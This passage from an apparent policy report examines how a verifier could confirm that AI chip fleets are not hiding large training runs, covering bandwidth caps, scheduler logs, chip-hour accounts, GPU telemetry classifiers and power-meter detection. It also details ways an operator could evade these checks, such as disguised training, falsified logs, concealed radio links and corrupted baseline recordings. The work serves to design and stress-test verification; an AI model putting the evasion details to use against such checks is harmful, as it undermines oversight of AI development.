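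If pods served only text, the cap could be lowered to about 6 MB/s by Lucid Computing's figures, and the 20 GB exchange would then take nearly an hour. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar arrangement, in which most pods serve only text and a few handle images and video under closer oversight.

Capping traffic in and out of a pod does not affect a training run that stays inside it. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a rack of 72 GB200s performs about 7 × 10^16 FLOP a second. It could match Covenant-72B's training compute in 77 days and pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in a little over five months. Matching Grok 4's training compute would take 220 years. Training inside a pod is therefore a serious gap in a treaty that restricts small models, but not in a rule that covers only runs of 10^26 FLOP or more.

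Reinforcement learning, which needs fewer exchanges, is a harder case for any of these caps.

### What a cap costs the operator

The proposed caps differ so much that they would impose very different burdens. Loading a model shows this most clearly.

| Proposal | Pod | Cap each way | Cap per chip | Time to load a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 1 Mbit/s | 0.008 Mbit/s | 93 days |
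| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 8 Mbit/s | 4 Mbit/s | 12 days |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | 1,000 Mbit/s | 14 Mbit/s | 2.2 hours |

Scher and Thiergart propose solving the loading problem by allowing full speed occasionally, such as once every 48 hours. An operator could misuse these periods to synchronise a training run. But at Llama's pace, each pod would train alone for nearly 28,000 steps between them, and tests have found losses after only 500.

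Sarbakysh and Moskvin offer a tighter solution. The operator would first send the weights to a server that the verifier trusts. That server would confirm that the weights belong to an approved model and then pass them to the pod. Loading needs a fast link only into the pod, so the cap on outgoing bandwidth could stay in place throughout.

Under a cap, an operator can serve a model across several racks only if all of those racks are in the same pod, including when prefill and decode run on different racks. The one-gigabyte key-value cache in Choi and colleagues' example would take eight seconds to cross a 1 Gbit/s link and more than two hours at 1 Mbit/s. A larger pod avoids the delay but has more memory and computing power for hidden training. Verifiers would have to revise pod sizes as models grow.

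Agents create a different difficulty because they search the web, run code and call other services, none of which could happen inside a pod under Lucid Computing's design. The model would instead output a tool request, and a program outside the pod would carry it out and send the result back as a new prompt. Lucid Computing expects this to need only modest re-engineering for ordinary text services, but considerably more for teams that debug interactively, install software as they go or fine-tune models on the same machines.

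Random routing also makes agents more expensive to run. Each new prompt may reach a different pod, which must repeat the prefill for the entire history. An agent that makes 50 tool calls with about 100,000 tokens of history would require five million tokens of prefill. A pod that kept the cache would process the history once and then only the new text. Lucid Computing includes the repeated text in its bandwidth figures and calls for more research on how random routing affects performance. For a fleet that mostly runs agents, the extra prefill could well cost more than everything else in the design.

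An operator would also lose the freedom to move chips between uses. DeepSeek, which shifts servers to research each night, could not do so for any job that needed several pods, and Microsoft's fleet would become less interchangeable. Scher and Thiergart's physical switch would make the loss temporary, since an operator could openly return a pod to full speed and accept closer checks while it ran at that speed. Operators would probably accept a cap most readily for the part of their fleet that serves users around the clock.

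### Hardware limiters and hidden links

Moving the limit into separate hardware would fix the prototype's greatest weakness, its dependence on software running on the server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering company Amodo built a prototype that does this in 2026. It limits bandwidth at each server tray with a data processing unit (DPU), a programmable network processor that sits between a server's network connection and its main processor. The verifier still has to trust the DPU and make sure that nobody bypasses it.

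Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an attempt to record a digital fingerprint of every packet on a 400 Gbit/s link. Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU reached only about 162 Gbit/s. Limiting traffic is simpler because the device only has to count bytes. A cap would also make fingerprinting much easier, since a link capped at 1 Gbit/s carries less than 1% of the traffic the DPU handled. A verifier could therefore install caps first and add checks on the content of the traffic later.

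Lucid Computing suggests placing two limiters in series, one made by each party, so that neither has to trust the other's device. The limiters don't need to read the traffic, so it can stay encrypted. Operators also have their own reason to install limiters, which is to protect model weights from theft. Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth as part of its protection against such theft, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. But a limit that makes each transfer take ten hours could deter training and still be useless against a thief, who needs only one successful transfer, while training needs many.

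The remaining problem is traffic that bypasses the limiter. Scher and Thiergart note that 500 Mbit/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed run. That is 500 times their cap, so one concealed radio in each pod could defeat it. They suggest enclosing pods in metal screens that block radio signals, and Lucid Computing proposes that inspectors open the servers to look for undeclared network parts. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator may need to compromise only a few devices, which could then relay combined gradients between pods. A small random sample of chips could easily miss those devices, so inspectors would have to examine every pod's external connections.

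## Scheduling records and chip-hour accounts

An operator that wants to keep its fast networks, rather than accept a bandwidth cap, could show what its chips did by using records that it mostly keeps already. Large operators log every job because they have to share scarce chips among teams and charge customers. These logs are evidence of past use, but the operator writes them, so a verifier needs to know how much of the fleet's chip time they account for and whether they match anyone else's records.

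### What a scheduler does and records

*MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta's cluster scheduler, also called MAST, assigns machines to tens of thousands of training workloads a day across roughly 100,000 GPUs.

An engineer submits a job, stating the number and type of chips it needs. MAST ranks it in a single worldwide queue, based on the team's priority and whether the team has used up its quota. Regional schedulers then search for suitable machines, and the region with the best placement gets the job. If no chips are free, MAST can save a checkpoint of a lower-priority job's state, stop that job and reuse its machines. A cluster manager starts the software, monitors it for faults and restarts the job from its last checkpoint if a machine fails.

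These steps produce a record of each job's owner, type, chips, location, start, end and restarts. The location is especially useful to a verifier because, combined with a map of the operator's network, it shows how closely the job's chips are connected. @Scale's *Scheduler and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024), a summary of an engineering talk, explains that Meta gave MAST such a map to use when placing jobs.

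But one log may not cover the whole fleet. MAST handles only training, and a separate program moves machines between training clusters and other uses. A verifier with only MAST's log couldn't tell what those machines did outside the training clusters. Google's Borg runs both services and batch jobs but, as Choudhury and colleagues explain, manages each cluster's queue separately. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common in research computing, also typically manages one cluster at a time. The verifier would have to combine the logs and compare them with a list of all the operator's chips.

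### A training run and a chatbot in the log

Large training runs stand out by the chip time they use. In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) analysed the Slurm jobs of a single project that used 800 H100s to adapt language models for Japanese medicine. Jobs that ran on one eight-chip server were 76.9% of all jobs but used 1.8% of the chip time. Jobs that ran on 17 or more servers were 3.3% of all jobs and used 73.3% of the chip time. A verifier looking for large runs could therefore skip most of the job records.

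The entries still need careful reading. In the same project, jobs that ended as "cancelled" took up 73.5% of chip time, because engineers set a generous maximum length for each run and cancelled it once the model stopped improving. A verifier who assumed that cancelled jobs had done little would miss most of the training. A long run can also appear as several shorter ones, and the verifier may have to join many entries to reconstruct it. At Meta, 99% of GPU workloads ran for less than about 66 hours before they finished or MAST interrupted them.

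A chatbot usually runs as an autoscaled service, which means that software adds copies of the model when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. These are illustrative entries for a large training run and a chatbot:

| Field | Synchronous training run | Autoscaled chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Model-development team | Product team |
| Job type | Training; all parts start together | Service; each copy starts separately |
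| Chips | 16,000 throughout | 1,600 at night, 2,200 at busy times |
| Placement | Neighbouring racks in one hall | Many small groups, perhaps in several cities |
| Start and end | Runs for weeks, then ends | No planned end; copies come and go daily |
| Restarts | One fault stops every chip, and all resume from a checkpoint | One fault stops one copy, and the others continue |

The training column resembles Llama 3's run. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) points out that Meta kept that run in one data centre, although MAST can schedule work across many.

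The owner and job type in a scheduling record are labels that a dishonest operator can choose freely. The pattern of chips, times and restarts is harder to fake, but it is becoming less reliable. Decoupled DiLoCo lets groups of chips join, leave and fail separately during training, so the log of a training run that uses it could look more like the log of a chatbot service.

### Cloud providers as record keepers

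When a developer rents its chips, the provider can keep a second set of records. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, much as banks do in enforcing rules on money laundering. Providers would record who used which chips and for how long, and check that use against what customers had declared. They would also protect models from theft and cut off customers that break the rules.

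Providers already have much of this information. They need the number of chips and hours of use for billing, and customers can hardly alter those figures. They also measure traffic between servers and power use, and some track how busy each chip is. In six interviews, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often used such data to improve their services. They don't normally inspect customers' code or data.

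Billing data alone would rule out large training runs for most customers. Someone who rents 5,000 H100s for a year gets 44 million chip-hours, too few for a training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Larger customers would declare the purpose of their jobs, and the provider would compare the declarations with its measurements and investigate doubtful cases. The provider could report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so most commercial information would stay private.

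Billing data reveals much less about a large AI lab. A lab might reserve 100,000 chips for a year and use them for training one month and serving the next, without any change in its bill. Some providers rent "bare metal", meaning machines on which the customer controls all the software. The lab can then run its own scheduler and keep the job log itself, while the provider has only billing data and measurements of power and network traffic.

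Heim and colleagues proposed extending the rules for cloud companies in the since-revoked Executive Order 14110 to cover domestic developers of frontier models. The order's rules covered only foreign customers.

### When the provider is also the developer

Google and Meta train frontier models on their own chips, so no outside provider keeps separate records. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, so that a company couldn't escape them by not counting itself as a customer. But they warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when the provider and developer are the same company or close partners, such as Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic. They suggest remedies including direct inspections, whistleblower schemes and operating licences that depend on compliance.

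If a lab rents chips from an unconnected provider, a false job log would have to match the provider's accounts. Google itself produces the job log, the chip inventory and any internal charge to DeepMind. Outside customers' bills could confirm some of the computing that goes to Google's cloud business, but not the half that DeepMind shares with internal products. A regulator could begin checking a rented fleet by comparing the two companies' records, but would need inspectors or meters from the start for a company that uses its own chips.

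### The chip-hour account

Checking individual jobs doesn't show that the operator has declared all of them. For that, it has to account for the time of the whole fleet. Scher and Thiergart describe the argument an operator would make, which is that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. A verifier can rule out a run of C FLOP if:

**unexplained chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × achievable utilisation < C**

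Peak speed is in FLOP per second, and 3,600 converts hours to seconds.

Suppose an operator has a million H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and a hidden run could achieve 40% utilisation. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 69 million chip-hours. The fleet has 720 million chip-hours in 30 days, so to rule out such a run, the operator must account for at least 90.4% of them. Over a year, the fleet has 8.76 billion chip-hours, and the required share rises to 99.2%.

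| Run to rule out (FLOP) | Share to explain over 30 days | Over 90 days | Over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 90.4% | 96.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 51.8% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 5 × 10^27 | None; the fleet is too small | None; the fleet is too small | 60.4% |

The test becomes stricter over longer periods because a slower run needs fewer chips at a time. The same 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 96,000 chips for 30 days but only 7,900 for a year, and a 1% error in the year's account could hide them. Separate monthly accounts don't solve this, because an operator that left 9% of its time unexplained every month would pass each monthly test and still have enough unexplained time for eleven such runs over the year. The verifier therefore has to carry unexplained hours forward from month to month.

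The verifier should also assume the highest speed a hidden run could achieve. In a benchmark on 512 H100s, Konishi and colleagues trained a model the size of GPT-3 at 815 trillion operations per second per chip, about twice the speed assumed above. At that speed, the verifier must account for 95.3% of the fleet's time over 30 days, or 99.6% over a year, to rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Scher and Thiergart would let the operator leave out chips that couldn't have taken part in a large run, such as those behind a bandwidth cap. If caps reliably excluded half of the million chips, the operator would need to explain 80.7% of the other half's time over 30 days, or 98.4% over a year. The exclusion would therefore help substantially over 30 days but only slightly over a year.

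### Recomputation and idle time

An operator could easily assign 99% of its chip-hours to named jobs, but it would be harder to show that the jobs needed all those hours. It might, for example, log 100,000 chips for work that needed only 80,000. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating the chip-hours a declared job should have needed by dividing its operations by the number one chip could usefully perform in an hour. They would use a deliberately high estimate of utilisation so that the operator couldn't pass off hidden work as inefficiency.

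An honest operator could fail this test. If the verifier assumes 40% utilisation and the jobs achieved 30%, the declared work accounts for only 75% of the chip-hours. The verifier could rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP on the million-chip fleet only if average utilisation were at least 36.1% for the 30-day test and 39.7% for the one-year test. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. They propose helping operators reach the assumed efficiency, but keeping average utilisation within about 0.3 percentage points of it for a year seems unrealistic.

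Recomputation makes the estimate even less certain. To save memory during training, chips often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third to the arithmetic. The chips perform these extra operations, but they don't count towards the training total, so an operator could pass off some hidden training as recomputation. Baker and colleagues consider limiting or banning recomputation, but a ban would make training considerably less efficient for honest operators. The problem hardly affects inference, which normally involves no recomputation.

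Idle time is more of a problem for serving, because demand varies through the day. Even MAST, with a constant queue of training jobs, left about 2% of GPU time unassigned over two weeks. On a million chips, that would be 175 million chip-hours a year, enough for two and a half runs of 10^26 FLOP. A job may also barely use the chips it has reserved. In the Japanese project, single-server jobs typically spent 69% of their time with their chips less than 20% busy.

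The verifier can't count hours as explained just because the log lists them as idle. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on the power supply to each server, which would show when its chips were active. Finding out what active chips were doing requires more detailed readings or re-running some of the declared work.

### Records that could expose a false log

A false log has to be consistent with the operator's other records, some of which outsiders also hold. Most of these records are too coarse to reveal a 1% error, but they could expose a larger deception.

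**Power bills** come from an outside supplier and show roughly how heavily a whole site was used. They could expose a log that listed tens of thousands of busy chips as idle, but not one that recorded training as serving, because the chips would use power either way. Small runs are also hard to detect. The 7,900 chips in the year-long run would draw about 9 megawatts out of the fleet's 1,100, or 0.8%. Baker and colleagues cite a 1–2% variation in Llama 3's training speed with the time of day, so ordinary fluctuations could easily hide a difference that small. An operator could also generate its own power, which wouldn't appear on the bill.

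**Token billing** gives a rough check on how many chips were needed for serving. If customers paid for far fewer tokens than the logged serving chips could have produced, the operator would have to explain the difference. Customers and payment companies keep their own records of these sales. But free users, flat-rate subscriptions and internal use don't produce a charge per token. The verifier would also need a current figure for tokens per chip-hour, since with an old one it would accept more serving chips than the work required.

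**Switch counters** record how much data passes through each network port. They could show large exchanges between racks that the operator had logged as separate copies of a chatbot, but they can't always show which job sent the data. Konishi and colleagues couldn't separate one training job's traffic from that of a smaller job on the same switches, and their one-minute readings smoothed out short bursts. Serving a mixture-of-experts model can also produce heavy traffic between its experts. The operator controls the switches, so it could falsify the counts.

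Storage traffic can reveal checkpoints. Konishi and colleagues' cluster was designed for jobs in which 256 chips training a 70-billion-weight model would save several terabytes every hour. Serving mainly reads finished weights, so regular writes on that scale from supposed serving machines would be suspicious. Storage records can also connect two jobs with different names if the second starts from a checkpoint that the first saved. They can't prove that training took place, because other work also writes large files. An operator could also make training harder to detect by saving checkpoints less often, though it would lose more work after a fault.

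**Staff testimony** can reveal a job's purpose, which the other records can't. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees. Engineers, cluster managers and the officials who ordered a hidden run might all know about it. An employee who didn't know could still notice that a declaration gave the wrong number of chips for a familiar project. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff regularly visit a building the verifier controls, so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. Testimony is unlikely to account for every chip-hour, though, and a state might be able to limit knowledge of the run to a small, loyal group.

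### Runs split across jobs and providers

A developer could try to disguise a large run as several smaller ones by dividing it among jobs, accounts or providers. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in finance, where someone splits a large payment to keep each part below a reporting limit. A single provider can detect this fairly easily, because it has the records for all its data centres and can add up a customer's chip-hours. If the developer splits the run among several providers, none of them has the full total.

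Heim and colleagues reply that a threshold just above existing models would make this difficult. They expected each new generation of models to need about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would have to divide a run among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold. That is less reassuring now, because a developer that split a run the size of Grok 4's equally among six providers would use less than 10^26 FLOP at each, and OpenAI and Anthropic already rent from several companies.

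Pooling the providers' records would work better, because a regulator could then add up each large customer's chip-hours across providers and look for jobs that start, stop and restart together. Heim and colleagues would have providers record the rate of computing as well as the total, because a developer could train part of a model with one provider and continue with another. Pooling depends on reliable identity checks to link accounts that belong to the same customer. It also requires competitors to share sensitive information, so Heim and colleagues call for a system that protects customers' privacy and takes antitrust law into account.

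Chip-hour accounts also need to be pooled across operators. If ten operators each had seven million unexplained chip-hours, every one would pass a test for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but together they would have just enough chip-hours to carry one out.

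## Recognising training from chip telemetry and electrical current

Job logs and electricity meters cannot prove what a busy chip is doing. More detailed readings can help, because training and inference draw power and fill memory in different patterns. In 2026, researchers published three tests of whether a verifier could tell the two apart on single chips and servers. They found undisguised training easy to recognise. But none of the tests covered a production fleet, where an error rate that looks tiny on one chip would produce thousands of false alarms an hour.

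### What a training step does to a chip

During the forward and backward passes, a chip's arithmetic circuits are busy and draw a lot of power. The optimizer update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so those circuits do less and the current falls. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this dip distinguishes training more than any other feature. The cycle repeats at a fairly steady rate, often about once a second. When many chips train together, their power also drops each time they stop to exchange gradients.

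Memory use climbs at the start of a training job, as the software allocates space for gradients and optimizer state, and then levels off. Temperature follows power after a delay, so it contains less detail than power readings.

Inference has no optimizer update and usually no steady cycle. Prefill draws high power in short bursts, while decode draws less because it spends more time waiting for memory. Serving software also adds and removes requests at every decode step, so the workload keeps changing.

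Average power is a poor guide to whether a chip is training. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a public dataset of GPU power recordings, includes a serving test in which power fluctuated close to the chip's limit when 64 or more requests ran at the same time. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and found that 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range of training. Some prefill jobs matched training almost exactly. A verifier therefore needs to look at how the readings change over time.

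### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that Nvidia chips already report: processor activity, memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server. Reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the job, and it reveals no code, weights or prompts.

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The rest included cryptocurrency mining, scientific computing and idle chips. The researchers reduced each 30-second window of readings to 166 numbers, such as the average power, its spread, and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then classified each window as training or not.

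The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Five-second windows worked almost as well. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted the classifier to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy on ordinary work was at least 99% in every case. A verifier might therefore not need to refit the classifier for each new Nvidia chip.

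In nearly half of the training runs, Rahman and Tajdari tried to disguise training as other work. Over five rounds, they tried new disguises and then improved the classifier in response. They changed how busy the chip appeared, reduced its memory use, imitated other software and mixed training with inference. A classifier fitted only to ordinary work missed many of these runs, including all those that used one particular disguise. After they fitted it to examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

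A regulator would also face disguises it had never seen, so Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on each family of disguises after leaving that family out of the fitting. Detection averaged 95.2% for disguises designed without knowledge of how the classifier worked. When the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, detection fell to 87% for one family and 43% for the other, which fine-tunes a small adapter instead of the whole model. A simple disguise designed without that knowledge, which kept the chip lightly loaded, also reduced detection to 59%.

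Disguised training was easier to catch when it ran across several chips, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%. This result is encouraging for a rule about frontier training, but the tests used at most eight chips in one server. The inference tests also left out serving many users at once, which is the main job of an inference fleet. All the chips came from Nvidia, so the results don't cover Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or AMD's GPUs.

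The results also depend on hardware that stops the operator from forging the readings. An outside meter can partly check those readings. For 49 of the workloads, Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's total power with a smart plug. Under some disguises, the computer used 180–230 watts more than the GPU's own reading, compared with 68–80 watts more during ordinary AI and scientific work. These disguises kept the computer's main processor busy, which the GPU's counters did not record.

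### A current probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp measured current from outside the chip, with a probe the verifier would own. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around the power cables of one H200. The coil took about ten million readings a second, in five-second recordings. The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, along with 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't been fitted to.

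Accuracy stayed above 92% even when the probe took as few as 38,000 readings a second. Slower sampling would make a fleet much cheaper to monitor because it produces less data. At two bytes per reading, probes on 100,000 chips would produce two terabytes a second at the full rate, but only about eight gigabytes at the lowest.

The 97% figure is not a good estimate of accuracy on a chatbot fleet, because the inference recordings contained no decoding. The chip repeatedly processed batches of fixed-length text, as in prefill. In one respect this made training and inference harder to tell apart, since prefill is the part of inference that most resembles training. But a real server also spends much of its time decoding, and its requests vary in length.

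Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training under four disguises, which slowed the training by 28–69%. They tested each disguise on a classifier fitted to the other three. The classifiers detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the fourth, which again used a small adapter. Adding a check for the dip in current during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%, but also caused some extra false alarms on recordings they hadn't used to set the check.

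At those speeds, a disguised run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long as an undisguised one, far short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want. The method's value against a state therefore depends on detecting the disguised run.

### Learning what declared work looks like

Both classifiers learn to recognise training from labelled examples. The verifier has to collect examples of training, anticipate how an operator might disguise it, and hope that the results carry over to the operator's own chips. Scher and Thiergart suggested that the verifier instead record the operator's declared work and later investigate anything that looks different. This makes evasion harder, because hidden training must resemble the declared work, not merely look unlike training.

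Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a similar probe, using 23.4 hours of recordings. Kimpson fitted a model to recordings of the declared work, which consisted of decode, prefill and idle time, and set the alarm level using separate recordings of decode and idle time. Without any examples of training, the model flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including those disguised in five ways.

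Kimpson also ran the model as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when the model flagged three out of five consecutive windows. Kimpson hid training episodes among inference, and the monitor caught all 188 that were scored, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. An operator that changed its serving software or added a new kind of model might also set it off without training anything. A classifier built to recognise training would raise fewer alarms over harmless changes, but it would also be more likely to miss training disguised in a new way.

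The approach also depends on complete recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all the prefill work. A company that serves a few models might be able to record everything it does, but the provider that served 9,174 models in a year would find this much harder unless one recording could stand for many models. Kimpson used one model with 168 million weights and didn't test how well the method works with a longer list of declared work.

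Recordings may also need to cover several days. Given a short recording from one day, the monitor flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of those from the rest of the same run.

An operator could try to corrupt the recordings by training while the verifier makes them. In one experiment, when training made up about 5% of the windows used to set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden run and raised no extra alarms on declared work. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recording and later test the monitor with training they run themselves. The test run has to closely resemble the declared work, because the corrupted monitor still caught more than 99% of ordinary training.

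Kimpson also tested whether classifiers carry over from one experiment to another. Kimpson fitted two classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's data, following their published method, and ran them on the new recordings. The one fitted to data that included disguised training flagged every window of honest prefill as training. The one fitted without it flagged only 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, as Kimpson's versions were also less accurate than the originals on the original data. Even so, both experiments used the same model of chip, and a verifier would face much bigger differences across a fleet.

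### False alarms across 100,000 chips

At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, too many for any inspectorate to investigate individually.

That number is very uncertain because it rests on a single alarm. By the usual statistical method, one alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible with anything from about 300 to 63,000 an hour across the fleet. The alarm also came while the chip was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The chip spent only 28 minutes decoding and did no prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decoding, but 28 minutes is too short a time to rule out several an hour on each chip.

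| Result | False alarms per chip per hour | Across 100,000 chips, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: 3.06% of 30-second windows | 3.7 | 367,000 |
| Kimpson: one alarm in 8.8 hours | 0.11 | 11,000 |
| Upper limit for idle time | 0.6 | 60,000 |
| Upper limit for decoding | 6.3 | 630,000 |

Kimpson reports both limits at 95% confidence. The first row is for a verifier that checks every chip every 30 seconds and counts each flagged window separately, so a job that the classifier misjudges for an hour counts 120 times.

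Most flags would also be wrong if training were uncommon in the fleet. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were training, a single check at Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would correctly flag 989 of them and wrongly flag about 3,030 others, so three-quarters of the flags would be false.

A longer trial would at least reduce the uncertainty. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises no more than one false alarm per chip per year, a verifier would need about 26,000 chip-hours of declared work without any alarms, which 100 chips could provide in 11 days. But even that rate would mean 11 false alarms an hour across 100,000 chips.

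### Pooling readings from many chips

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, so a verifier can ignore an isolated chip flagged as training and look for large groups of chips that stay flagged together. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, each check of a 72-chip rack would flag about two chips if the rack were serving and 71 if it were training. If the errors were independent, a rule that required flags on at least half the chips would almost never give a false alarm.

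Adding the chips' power together also makes training easier to detect. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, explain that when chips work in step, their combined signal grows in proportion to the number of chips, while independent fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 chips, the ratio of signal to fluctuations would be 100 times higher than with one.

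However, errors in a real fleet won't be independent, because chips that serve the same model do similar work. A classifier that mistakes prefill for training on one chip may do so throughout a prefill pool. Combining the results from thousands of these chips would then produce one convincing false alarm. A useful fleet trial would therefore have to cover many kinds of legitimate work, as well as many hours.

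The verifier also needs a reliable way to choose the groups. Pooling by job would follow a training run most closely, but the operator could falsify the job log it relies on. Pooling by rack or pod relies on cables that an inspector can check. It would work less well if an operator spread a run thinly across many racks, but this would slow the run by forcing more of its traffic onto slower links.

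### The power of a whole building

A meter on a building's electricity supply measures all the chips together. Data-centre engineers noticed a difference between training and inference at this scale before anyone proposed using it for verification. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) studied production clusters at Microsoft. Training clusters came within about 3% of the power available to them, because their chips reached peak power together. Inference clusters left about 21% unused, because their servers peaked at different times.

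This difference in spare power would not be a reliable test of what a cluster is doing. The study by Patel and colleagues aimed to use the spare power, and their system, POLCA, could fit 30% more servers into an inference cluster. An operator that adopted it would remove much of the difference.

Newer measurements focus on how quickly power changes. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports data from large training jobs at Microsoft. Chips ran near their maximum power while computing and could fall close to idle while exchanging gradients. Most of the variation occurred at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second, and the swings could reach tens of megawatts within one data centre. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that a large cluster's load may fall by 80–95% in a fraction of a second. Inference causes smaller swings because fewer servers work in step, according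 to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

The timing of these swings could help a verifier decide whether several halls are training one model, which ownership records and network maps can't always show. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that when one synchronous job runs across several campuses, each campus's power draw follows the same rhythm. Low-communication training would weaken this evidence because the halls could run at different speeds between exchanges, though each would still have its own rhythm.

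Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a verifier could use a building's power meter to detect the rhythm of training. Their method divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then searches for a strong frequency that persists from frame to frame. The search allows the frequency to drift slowly, as it does in real training when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. Engineers developed this kind of search for sonar, and astronomers use it to look for gravitational waves.

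In tests on simulated power readings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute windows. The simulated training pattern came from published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference pattern themselves and haven't compared it with a real serving site. They also warn that a pool of prefill servers or a large batch of offline inference could have a rhythm like training's.

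Of eight ways tested to disguise the rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. The strongest version hid 73% of the five-minute windows, but combining a full day of windows still detected 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a small experiment with a 30-million-weight model, training with this disguise needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. Another version needed 267% more and hid less. Nobody knows whether the increase in computing would be similar for a frontier model.

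### Where to put the meters

The simulated method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Existing equipment may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 GB200 chips. The site's power-control software averages readings over seven seconds, which would blur several training steps together. A verifier would probably have to install its own meters, which would also avoid relying on the operator's.

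The site has five buildings and 60 main switchboards, each supplying about 1,400 of the chips. Metering every switchboard would take 60 devices, compared with 83,000 current probes. If the method worked as well there as in the simulation, and each meter ran a new day-long test each day with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the site would have a false alarm about every 17 days.

Metering at this level would also make smaller runs easier to find. A single meter for a million-chip fleet would probably miss the 7,900-chip run that could reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the operator kept those chips together, they would fill five to six of Meta's switchboards. In the simulation, undisguised training was still detectable when it made up only a fifth of the computing load behind the meter.

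### Honest operators also hide the signal

Electricity companies don't want large loads that rise and fall every second, because the swings can damage generators and disturb the grid. Operators therefore have a legitimate reason to remove the pattern that the verifier is looking for.

Meta's engineers keep power use steady with software that runs meaningless calculations whenever the chips would otherwise draw less power. Ardestani and colleagues report that the software completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power readings and slowed the work by less than 3%. Choukse and colleagues built a similar program that reduced performance by less than 5%. NVIDIA has added controls to its GB200 chips that set a minimum power level and limit how fast power can change.

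This cheap, ordinary software is a bigger problem for building-level detection than the elaborate disguises in the simulation. A building with a flat power reading could still be running training, and the operator would have an innocent explanation for the reading.

If the operator smooths its power with batteries, the verifier can place a meter between the batteries and the chips. It could also measure the batteries, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training. Neither works against software smoothing, which runs filler calculations so that the chips themselves draw steady power. A probe on each chip might still pick up finer differences between real training and the filler, but this needs testing on production smoothing software.

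The verifier could instead ask why an inference hall needs smoothing. Serving causes smaller power swings than training, so there is less reason to use electricity on filler calculations. A rule could require operators to switch off smoothing software in halls they declare as inference fleets, or to explain why they need it.

### Counting computation from energy

Measuring total energy instead of looking for patterns wouldn't normally let a verifier tell training from inference, because the verifier doesn't normally know how many tokens the chips processed. Rahman and Tajdari estimate that training on a token takes about three times as much energy as running the forward pass alone, so an operator could train on a third as many tokens and use about as much energy as the declared inference would.

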